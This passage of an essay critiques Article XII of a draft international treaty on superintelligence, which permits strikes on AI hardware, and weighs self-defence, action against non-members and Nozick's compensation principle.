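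Yudkowsky's later position is more detailed. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty. Article XII authorises "protective actions", from hacking to military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may not use an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. They must publicly state their targets and the conditions under which they will stop, and a council reviews each action.

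*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a similar clause. It treats narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort but argues that they must remain available against people who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. Such people may intend no harm, so a right of self-defence against them would have to rest on the danger that their system escapes.

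Article XII of the draft treaty leaves some of the old problems in place. A single member may act on what it considers credible evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterwards, so the most fearful member could still start a war. The article invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but it permits force when a state "imminently intends" to work on superintelligence, so only the research has to be imminent, and that research may be years away from harming anyone.

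A strike is harder to justify against a state that never joined the treaty. A treaty's members cannot consent on a non-member's behalf, and their promise not to treat protective actions as provocations does not bind it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, gives its members no right to bomb a non-member for building a reactor. The enforcers would have to rely instead on the argument from loss of control, and the size of that risk is uncertain.

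Nozick let the dominant agency forbid outsiders' risky trials only if it compensated them. If the same condition applies to states, members of an AI treaty who forbid a poor country to build a superintelligence might have to offer it a share in the benefits of the safer AI they keep for themselves. Article XII does not provide for such compensation.
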